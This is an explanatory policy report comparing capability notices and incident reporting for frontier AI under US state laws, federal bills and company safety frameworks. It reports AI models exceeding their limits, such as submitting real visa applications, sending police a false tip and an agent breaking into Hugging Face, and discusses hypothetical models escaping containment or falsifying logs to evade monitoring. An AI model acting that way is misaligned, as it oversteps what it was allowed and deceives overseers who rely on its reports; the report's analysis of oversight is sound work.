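# Advance Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities and After-the-Fact Incident Reporting

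## What is reported to governments, and when

A company can tell the government when its AI model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, even if nobody has yet used it that way. Or it can tell the government after something has gone wrong. During 2026, AI models broke out of their test environments several times, and members of Congress and White House officials began to argue over what companies should have to report.

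These are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often identify them by the amount of computation used in training, the long automated process in which a model learns from data. Few companies can afford to train one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as *developers*, the companies that train such models. The Forum is an industry body and the list covers only its own members, so it omits Elon Musk's xAI and every Chinese developer.

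Developers learn what a model can do or tends to do by running structured tests called *evaluations*. A tester might put the model in a replica of a company's network and tell it to steal a file. Evaluations can go wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026, none of which the department processed.

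The large developers also publish *safety frameworks*, policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Most of these are based on *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. The company promises to take further precautions when a model reaches a threshold, such as tightening its security or holding back a release.

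A *capability notice* is a report to a government that is due because a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold, whether or not any harm has occurred. It is like a call that a warehouse owner must make to the fire department when explosives first arrive. An *incident report* is due because a defined event has happened, like a call the owner need only make after an explosion. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a crate of explosives falling off a forklift without going off. A *proxy trigger* stands in for danger without measuring it, as floor area does if every warehouse above a certain size must be registered, whatever is inside. For AI models, the usual proxies are the size of the training run, a calendar date and a planned release.

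Companies also share information with governments that no rule requires them to report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this information sharing as ongoing, voluntary and two-way, whereas an incident report goes one way, from company to authority, after a specific event. The Forum includes "capabilities of concern" in voluntary sharing, and gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a novel capability. Whether companies should be required to report such capabilities is a large part of the dispute.

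### One model, from training to discovery

The model Heron and its dates are invented. The right-hand column gives the report that a rule could require at each point, but no government requires all of these reports.

| Date | What happens | Report that could fall due |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Training begins, with more computation than a limit set in law | Notice on a proxy trigger (training size) |
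| May 4 | An evaluation shows that Heron can break into a well-defended network unaided | Capability notice |
| May 18 | The developer's engineers start using Heron internally; a copy running as an agent, acting by itself with software tools, tries to reach the open internet and a firewall stops it | Report of a near miss |
| June 1 | The developer is 30 days from release | Notice on a proxy trigger (planned release) |
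| July 1 | Release to the public | None, unless the rule ties a notice to the release itself |
| August 12 | A criminal gang gets past Heron's safeguards and uses it to enter hospital networks; nobody notices | Incident report, if the rule counts misuse and someone finds out |
| September 9 | The gang locks the hospitals' records and emergency rooms turn patients away | Incident report, but the developer does not yet know that Heron was involved |
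| September 30 | Investigators trace the attack to Heron | The time allowed for the incident report starts to run |
| October 15 | | Last day for the incident report, if the developer has 15 days |

*Lead time* is the time from when a government receives a report to when the harm it concerns occurs. If the developer files every notice on its due date and the incident report on the last permitted day, the lead time is 242 days for the training notice, 128 for the capability notice and 100 for the release notice. The incident report has a lead time of minus 36 days, although it might still arrive before the gang attacks another hospital.

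These numbers misleadingly make the earliest notice look best. On January 10 Heron can do nothing, and officials learn only that somebody has started a large training run. The example also favors capability notices, because the May evaluation found the dangerous ability. If the testers had missed it, no capability notice would have been due, and the government might have first learned of the problem from the hospitals.

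Real cases also depart from the order in the table. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation involving an unreleased model. A notice tied to that model's release could not have come before the breach.

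*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document dated October 16 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls events of this kind "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump has ordered the executive branch to use in place of "artificial intelligence". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits or human oversight that its operator imposed. An event can qualify without affecting outsiders. If the firewall had failed on May 18, Heron's developer would have had a control incident even if the agent had then done nothing harmful. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that risked becoming a control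 incident, which is a lower bar than risking serious harm.

The hospital attack, by far the worst event in Heron's history, would not count as a control incident, because the agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed, and the gang directed these. A government would need two definitions to receive reports of what happened on both May 18 and September 9.

### Trigger, clock, recipient, penalty

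A reporting duty needs a trigger (the fact that makes a report due), a deadline, a recipient and, if it is to have force, a penalty for not reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, a bill that was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, has all four. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would require a "covered incident" to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

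The Act's reporting requirement may not cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's model was unreleased and in a structured test when the incident began. One could argue that the agent had left the test by the time it reached Hugging Face, but on a plain reading OpenAI might have owed no report.

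With clocks, the starting point can matter more than the length. Cybersecurity law offers a model. Under the rule that CISA has drafted for critical infrastructure, a company would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, counted from when it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred, as National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains. (The rule takes its name from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so companies do not yet owe these reports.)

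A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does nothing to speed up discovery. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer writes that the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that started at discovery. A shorter deadline would have sped up the report by days at most, but better monitoring could have sped it up by weeks.

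Very short deadlines also have a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a deadline assumes the company has already found the root cause, officials will get premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members would file these reports, so they have a stake in the issue, but the cybersecurity rule handles the problem sensibly by calling for a quick first report, then supplements as the company learns more.

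A report is of little use to an office that cannot act on it, and US proposals differ on which office should receive reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would also have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department, so the draft combines incident reports from developers with something close to a capability notice from evaluators.

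The Commerce Department already houses the small federal center that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A notice that a model has crossed a technical threshold is harder to interpret than an incident report about locked hospital records. It requires staff who can judge what the threshold means, and the center can't hire many of them on $10 million a year.

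A company that faces no penalty for failing to report may stay quiet. But a candid report shows what the company knew and when, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want that evidence. Legislators therefore have to weigh the penalty for not reporting against the legal risk of reporting.

### The federal position in the United States

In an explainer that CNA carried on September 16, 2026, Reuters found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities that had not already caused concrete harm. General laws require some disclosures. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. But if a developer finds something alarming in a test, and no data is stolen and investors lose nothing,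 it may have no clear obligation to tell the public. This was the situation on May 4 and May 18 in the Heron example.

On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that they voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On October 4, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the task force announced that notifying the government and repairing harm was "not optional". RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish account of the announcement, notes that the task force specified no penalties. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, then cited the visa case as a reason it was considering mandatory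 reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

The agencies' October guidance did not fill the gap either. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance's reporting stage calls on companies to meet their existing legal duties and to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily.

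By November, task force officials had advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. National standards for developers' incident reports were still being prepared on November 12, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The same story says that under voluntary disclosure, AI companies often revealed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

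Congress had not changed the law by the end of November, so, as in September, developers had no general federal duty to send capability notices or incident reports about AI as such. Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, mentions several bipartisan proposals, including on incident reporting, that "have yet to become law". The FRONTIER Act, one of the main House bills, was still being rewritten, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (December 1, 2026). Some bills would require earlier warning. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one, introduced on June 25, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes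 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028.

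These state laws mostly require companies to report events, while the companies' own frameworks are based on what a model can do. An official who hears about Heron on May 4 has four months to act, but has to take the developer's word for a test result and may not know what to do with the time. Someone who first hears on October 15 can send staff to the hospitals to check. The choice between the two kinds of report depends on how useful the extra months are, how well anyone outside the company could verify the May result, and why lawmakers and companies settled on different triggers.

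## Capability notices and what counts as reaching a threshold

A law that made Heron's May 4 test result reportable might read as follows (the wording is invented):

> A developer shall notify the Department of Commerce within 72 hours after its chief safety officer concludes that a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, or that the developer cannot rule this out. The notice shall include the test results, the safeguards in place and a list of those with access to the model.

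The clause specifies an ability, a decision-maker, a deadline, a recipient and the contents of the notice. It doesn't specify which test the developer must run or what result counts as "can break into". A developer who wanted to avoid reporting would look for a loophole there first, though the other parts can have gaps too.

### The parts of a notice

The ability a rule names determines which models it covers. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. The framework sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. Tier 2 includes models that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. Heron could belong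 in either tier, depending on what "well-defended" means.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Of the other two, one covers AI systems in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the other covers the automation of research. None covers breaking into networks, so Heron could cross a threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic.

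Companies also measure abilities against different baselines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, collects wording from twelve developers' policies. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On one reading of Meta's wording, a model enables nothing uniquely if another company's model already gives the same help, so a rule copied from Meta would not require notice for the second model, even if it were equally dangerous. A fixed baseline year like OpenAI's avoids this problem.

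The test for reaching a threshold is hard to write into a rule because companies keep changing their tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. OpenAI runs automated evaluations that approximate the dangerous ability. A weak result can help rule the ability out, but a strong one does not prove the model has it. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment".

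A numerical cut-off would be easier to enforce than a judgment, but it can still be ambiguous, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was. Under the company's February 2026 definition, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified the growth of capabilities.

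In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. The company now looks for progress at twice the rate it would expect and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would fit into one. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much it would have slowed without them. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Congress had copied the April wording into a statute, a court might have had to settle a question that Anthropic settled by revising the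 wording.

The company itself usually makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board normally learns of their decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators a similar role. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

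The evaluators' 72 hours would run from the end of their assessment. Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses certain greatly increased risks. If the company takes two months to make that determination, the 30 days begin only after those two months. The 128 days of lead time for Heron's capability notice assumed that the developer drew its conclusion on the day of the test. The developer could have spent May and June debating the result, released the model on July 1, and still not have been required to give notice. The "reasonably believes" standard used in cybersecurity would start the reporting period sooner, since people usually believe something before they formally determine it.

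Companies have been vague about who would receive a notice and what it would contain. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned "a relevant U.S. Government entity", and Google DeepMind's mentions sharing "relevant information" with "appropriate government authorities". A fuller notice could borrow from the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These describe the threat, the test evidence, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The public versions can omit trade secrets and anything that would help someone cause harm. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and outside reviewers sometimes receive a nearly complete one. The policy governing these reports does not list any government as a recipient.

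### Deciding on safeguards and telling a government

Companies wrote most of this wording to decide what safeguards a model needs, and they can make and act on those decisions without telling anyone outside. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared. Under the policy METR quotes, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. Amazon applies safeguards when its evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft uses its ratings to decide on mitigations and deployment. Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk of a model that reaches its critical threshold.

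California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but that provision does not require them to tell the state when a model crosses one.

A threshold that works well for safeguards can work badly for notices. A company applying its own policy only has to convince itself, so it can rely on judgment and err on the side of caution. A government enforcing a reporting duty would have to show that the company should have reached a different conclusion, which is hard to do when the standard is a holistic judgment. Using one threshold for both could also make companies slower to declare that a model has crossed it, because they might fear how officials would respond. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The report does not link the suspension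 to any notice from the company, but other developers will have noticed that the government was willing to do this.

The threshold also has to be above what ordinary models can do, because officials learn little from a notice if every new model triggers one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by requiring developers who sign it to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached.

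### What the companies have promised

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, searched leading developers' policies for commitments to notify governments. It found one at Anthropic, which has since dropped it, and one at Google DeepMind.

| Company | Document | Promise to notify a government of a capability | What qualifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
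| Anthropic (superseded) | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | "Will notify" | The model must need stronger safeguards than the company's ordinary ones |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | None | |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | None found | External reporting concerns incidents |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 2025 | "Aim to share" | The risk must be unmitigated and material, and sharing must help safety |
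| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of late 2025 | None found | |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of late 2025 | None found | |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of late 2025 | None in its threshold wording | Thresholds guide mitigations and deployment |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of late 2025 | None in its threshold wording | Thresholds guide safeguards |

The Institute did not cover Microsoft or Amazon, so the table's entries for them rely on the threshold passages that METR quotes. Either company may promise notice elsewhere in its framework. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are about a year old, and companies have been revising their frameworks quickly.

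Anthropic's 2025 clause depended on its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and the company promised to notify the government if a model required more than that. The clause disappeared in February 2026, when a complete rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect as version 3.0, and none of the four revisions since then has restored it. The changelog does not mention the removal, and its entry for February simply refers readers to a separate announcement. Anthropic still promises to share its policy recommendations on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers, but it does not have to tell them that a model has reached the threshold. (These gaps are in the policy itself. Anthropic handles legal duties in other documents, including a compliance framework for California's law that Anthropic has also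 published.)

Anthropic rewrote the policy because it no longer wanted to promise precautions that its competitors might not take. It argued that if careful companies paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. This is a fair defense of dropping a promise to pause, but it is weaker when applied to the notice clause, because Anthropic could tell the government about a dangerous model whatever its rivals did. Giving notice might still put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage if officials responded by holding up a release.

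The Risk Reports partly make up for the loss, since officials can read them like anyone else. But Anthropic may publish them months after a model reaches a threshold, without the most sensitive details.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework describes how staff decide whether an incident is reportable, gather information and send it to the authorities by the legal deadline. It has no equivalent process for a model that reaches a new risk tier. Officials might still learn of a new ability because the company considers feedback from the US government and the European Commission when it assesses risks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the older document that defines its own thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That framework covers biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and the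 rewrite could add a notice clause that the 2025 version lacks.

Google DeepMind's promise applies only if the company itself assesses that a model has reached one of its "critical capability levels" and the model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. Even then, the company only "aims" to share information, and only where doing so "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". It could therefore decline to notify anyone in almost any realistic case without breaking its promise.

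Some of these companies have a clearer arrangement for telling each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Institute says it is unclear how the agreement works in practice. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it has government contacts for biological and cyber risks and a protocol for reaching them within 24 hours. Z.ai said this in an answer about emergency response, so the protocol may not apply to a dangerous test result.

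### Approaching, reached, and unable to rule out

A test can have several outcomes, and a clause may require notice for only some of them. The table shows how the two real promises would apply to Heron if both companies had a threshold for breaking into well-defended networks.

| Finding | What it could mean for Heron | Anthropic's 2025 clause | Google DeepMind's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the threshold | Heron gets in if a tester helps with one step | No notice | No notice |
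| Unable to rule it out | Heron fails, but the testers had only two days and outdated tools | Probably notice | Probably no notice |
| Reached, without adequate safeguards | Heron gets in unaided | Notice | Company aims to share, if the risk is material |
| Reached, with safeguards in place | Heron gets in unaided in the lab, but the version for customers refuses to try | Notice | No notice |

Anthropic's 2025 notice clause probably applied when the company could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, because its policy had since October 2024 required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from one. If it could not make that case, the model would presumably need stricter safeguards, and that need triggered the notice.

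Developers often cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to establish with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot show that the model hasn't. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A rule requiring notice only when a model has definitely reached a threshold would have allowed OpenAI to wait before disclosing this evidence.

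Requiring notice whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a convincing negative result removes the duty to report. If the rule covers only thresholds that a model has definitely reached, a developer can avoid a notice by stopping its tests early. The broader rule has a drawback, though. As models become too capable for the available tests, developers might be unable to rule out any threshold and would send a notice for every model. Officials would then need the evidence behind each notice to tell which were urgent.

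Reporting that a model is approaching a threshold would give the earliest warning, but "approaching" is the hardest finding to define. Anthropic used to have a safety buffer of six times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training efficiency, to detect danger while a model was still well short of it. The company dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict its size confidently. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. OpenAI may bring in outside experts to test the safeguards of a model approaching a new tier, so it evidently thinks it can recognize such a model, but it does not define "approaching".

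The exception for models with safeguards would matter most in Heron's case. Suppose its developer tests the safeguards in June, finds them adequate and releases the model. A government relying on Google DeepMind's clause would not be notified. If the gang then got past the safeguards in August, officials would not know that a model with this ability was on the market. The exception spares a small agency from many notices about risks that companies have dealt with, but it also means that officials hear about a dangerous ability only if the company doubts its own safeguards.

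Safeguards make more sense as a condition for blocking a model than for requiring notice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement on the bill's aim by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. A court should know about the safeguards before it stops a product, whereas a notice can simply describe them to the official who receives it.

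### Models that a notice could miss

A developer that never tests Heron won't find that it has reached a threshold, so it will have no obligation to act. Google DeepMind's promise applies if the company "assesses" that a model has reached a critical level, and Amazon's safeguards apply when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test, and seven include measures to draw out a model's full abilities. METR did not include xAI's policy in either group.

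Poor testing can have the same effect as no testing. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model's abilities to be low. A drafter could deal with untested models by shifting the burden of proof, so that a model above a certain training size with no completed test by a set date would count as one whose dangerous abilities the developer cannot rule out.

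A model that stays inside the company can also go without a capability notice, although such models can do damage, as in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's May 2026 framework mainly covers released models, but it extends to internal ones in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent human oversight. An unreleased Heron that followed its operators' instructions might therefore fall outside that framework, although the Preparedness Framework would still require safeguards during development if Heron reached the Critical level.

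Anthropic's policy requires analyses of some internal models, but fewer than it did in February. Version 3.0 of the policy required the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks under any of its thresholds. By July the requirement covered only the risks of sabotage and automated research. Anthropic would not have to publish an early analysis of an internal model that could help make a biological weapon but posed neither of those risks.

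California goes further than the companies here. The law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is similar to a capability notice, but the assessment triggers the duty, whether or not the model has reached a threshold.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release if someone connects it to better software tools or fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen examples). OpenAI allows for this by treating each test as a lower bound on what a model can do. In Europe, it will update a model's safety report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities or if new uses materially increase the risk. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. An update is unnecessary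 if, among other exceptions, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, so the older model might remain on sale with a new ability that its report doesn't cover.

A notice clause written only for new models would miss these changes. The clause could instead apply whenever a developer learns that any model it has released now has the named capability, with the deadline counted from that day. This would still depend on someone telling the developer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, someone else can fine-tune a private copy and the developer may never find out. For such models, the developer would have to fine-tune a copy itself before release and report what that copy could do.

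## Incident reports and what must have happened

A law on incident reports has to list the events that count. The list in California's 2025 law, SB 53, has become the American model. New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word, and the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), adopts it with changes. The enacted California text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", defined as any of four events. The table compares them with the list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July.

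| Event | California's SB 53 (law) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorization | Counts only if death or bodily injury results | Always counts |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Counts; damage to property can be enough | Counts, with a wider definition of catastrophic risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always counts |
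| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Counts without any harm, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

In California, incidents involving weights and losses of control are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury, but the other two events don't have this condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's otherwise helpful explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists a loss of control that causes major property damage as reportable, but for loss of control the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.

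### Stolen weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model where its developer can't monitor it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies Heron's weights in June and the developer notices within a week. The developer doesn't have to report the theft to California, because nobody has been hurt. In November the service uses its copy to sabotage a water plant, and a worker is burned. Even if the burn is minor, the theft has now resulted in bodily injury and is reportable, five months after the state could have started warning water plants. The developer may still not know to report it, because it may never learn that the service used its model in the attack.

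The same California act defines critical safety incidents more broadly in its whistleblower provisions, which protect employees whose job is to deal with such incidents. There, a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to property. An employee could therefore be legally protected because she manages a kind of incident that her company doesn't have to report.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the June theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The drawback of dropping the injury condition is that trivial events count too. An engineer who opens the weights file out of curiosity, without permission, has gained unauthorized access. Read literally, the bill might also cover every hobbyist who alters a published model in a way its license forbids.

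### Harm from a catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk has a long definition in California, and each part of it narrows what a developer must report. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. In that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of these things:

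- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The hospital attack in the Heron example might not qualify, however many patients it harmed. It involved no chemical or biological weapon, and a criminal gang was directing the model. If the gang gave Heron one instruction and left it alone for a month, the attack might count as happening without meaningful human oversight. If gang members approved each step, it probably would not. The attorney general, who enforces the law, might argue instead that the developer lost control of Heron when the gang got past the model's safeguards. That argument would require only one injured patient, but it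 stretches the meaning of losing control, since Heron was doing what its user asked.

The FRONTIER Act would cover more attacks of this kind because it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". If Heron wrote new malicious software for the gang, the developer would probably have to report the attack once the harm was large enough, whoever was in charge. The bill does not define a cyber weapon, so people could still dispute whether it covers an attack in which the gang used Heron only to find its way around the hospitals' networks.

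The state laws are also unclear about how much harm must have occurred. A risk of more than 50 casualties most naturally "materializes" when there are more than 50 casualties. On that reading, a developer that learns of 20 deaths from an attack still in progress can wait to report it. Another reading is that the risk starts to materialize with the first death. California's act must be construed liberally, which favors the second reading.

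The word "foreseeable" creates a different gap, because a developer could argue that a disaster nobody foresaw did not come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and so was not a reportable incident. Governments probably most need to hear about those disasters. The argument would be weak for biological weapons or hacking, because every large developer already tests for them.

### Loss of control

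None of the American texts defines "loss of control". This matters less under California's law, which also requires an injury, so few cases get as far as a dispute over the phrase. Without that condition, whether an incident must be reported depends on how the phrase is read. OpenAI's agents were almost certainly out of control when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but nobody has reported any injuries from that intrusion, so this part of California's law would not have covered it. An agent that deletes a folder after its user told it not to is also, in a small way, out of control. Two developers could both read the FRONTIER Act honestly, and one might file two reports while the other files two thousand. The bill lets the Commerce Department set formats and procedures for reports, but its list of rulemaking powers does not include defining this term.

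The injury condition also weakens California's rule for emergencies. A developer that learns a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the rule applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If Heron escaped into a hospital's network and began changing drug doses, the 24 hours would not start until a patient had been hurt, unless Heron had also deceived its developer in the way described below. Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape itself would be an incident, so the developer would have to alert an authority within a day of discovering the danger.

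### Deception of the developer

None of the American texts requires harm for the fourth event, so it is the closest they come to early warning. Suppose Heron's developer requires its agents to log every command, and Heron falsifies its log to hide that it has been reading restricted files. This could count, because Heron deceived its developer to defeat monitoring. It would not count if Heron had fooled a customer instead, or if it had lied about finishing a task but had not tried to get around any control.

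The deception must also happen outside any test meant to provoke it, and it must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges whether it does, much as companies judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. One falsified log might come from a bug, or it might show that Heron would hide preparations for a cyberattack, and a company that prefers not to report can choose the first explanation.

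### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a broader definition when the governor signed it in December 2025. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. An amendment replaced that definition with California's four events, including both injury conditions. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

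New York can extend its reporting rules more easily than California can. The New York State Assembly's companion bill, *A. 9449*, lets the state's new AI office consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the state law's definitions, and the definitions it must review concern which models and developers the law covers. Changing what counts as an incident in California would take new legislation.

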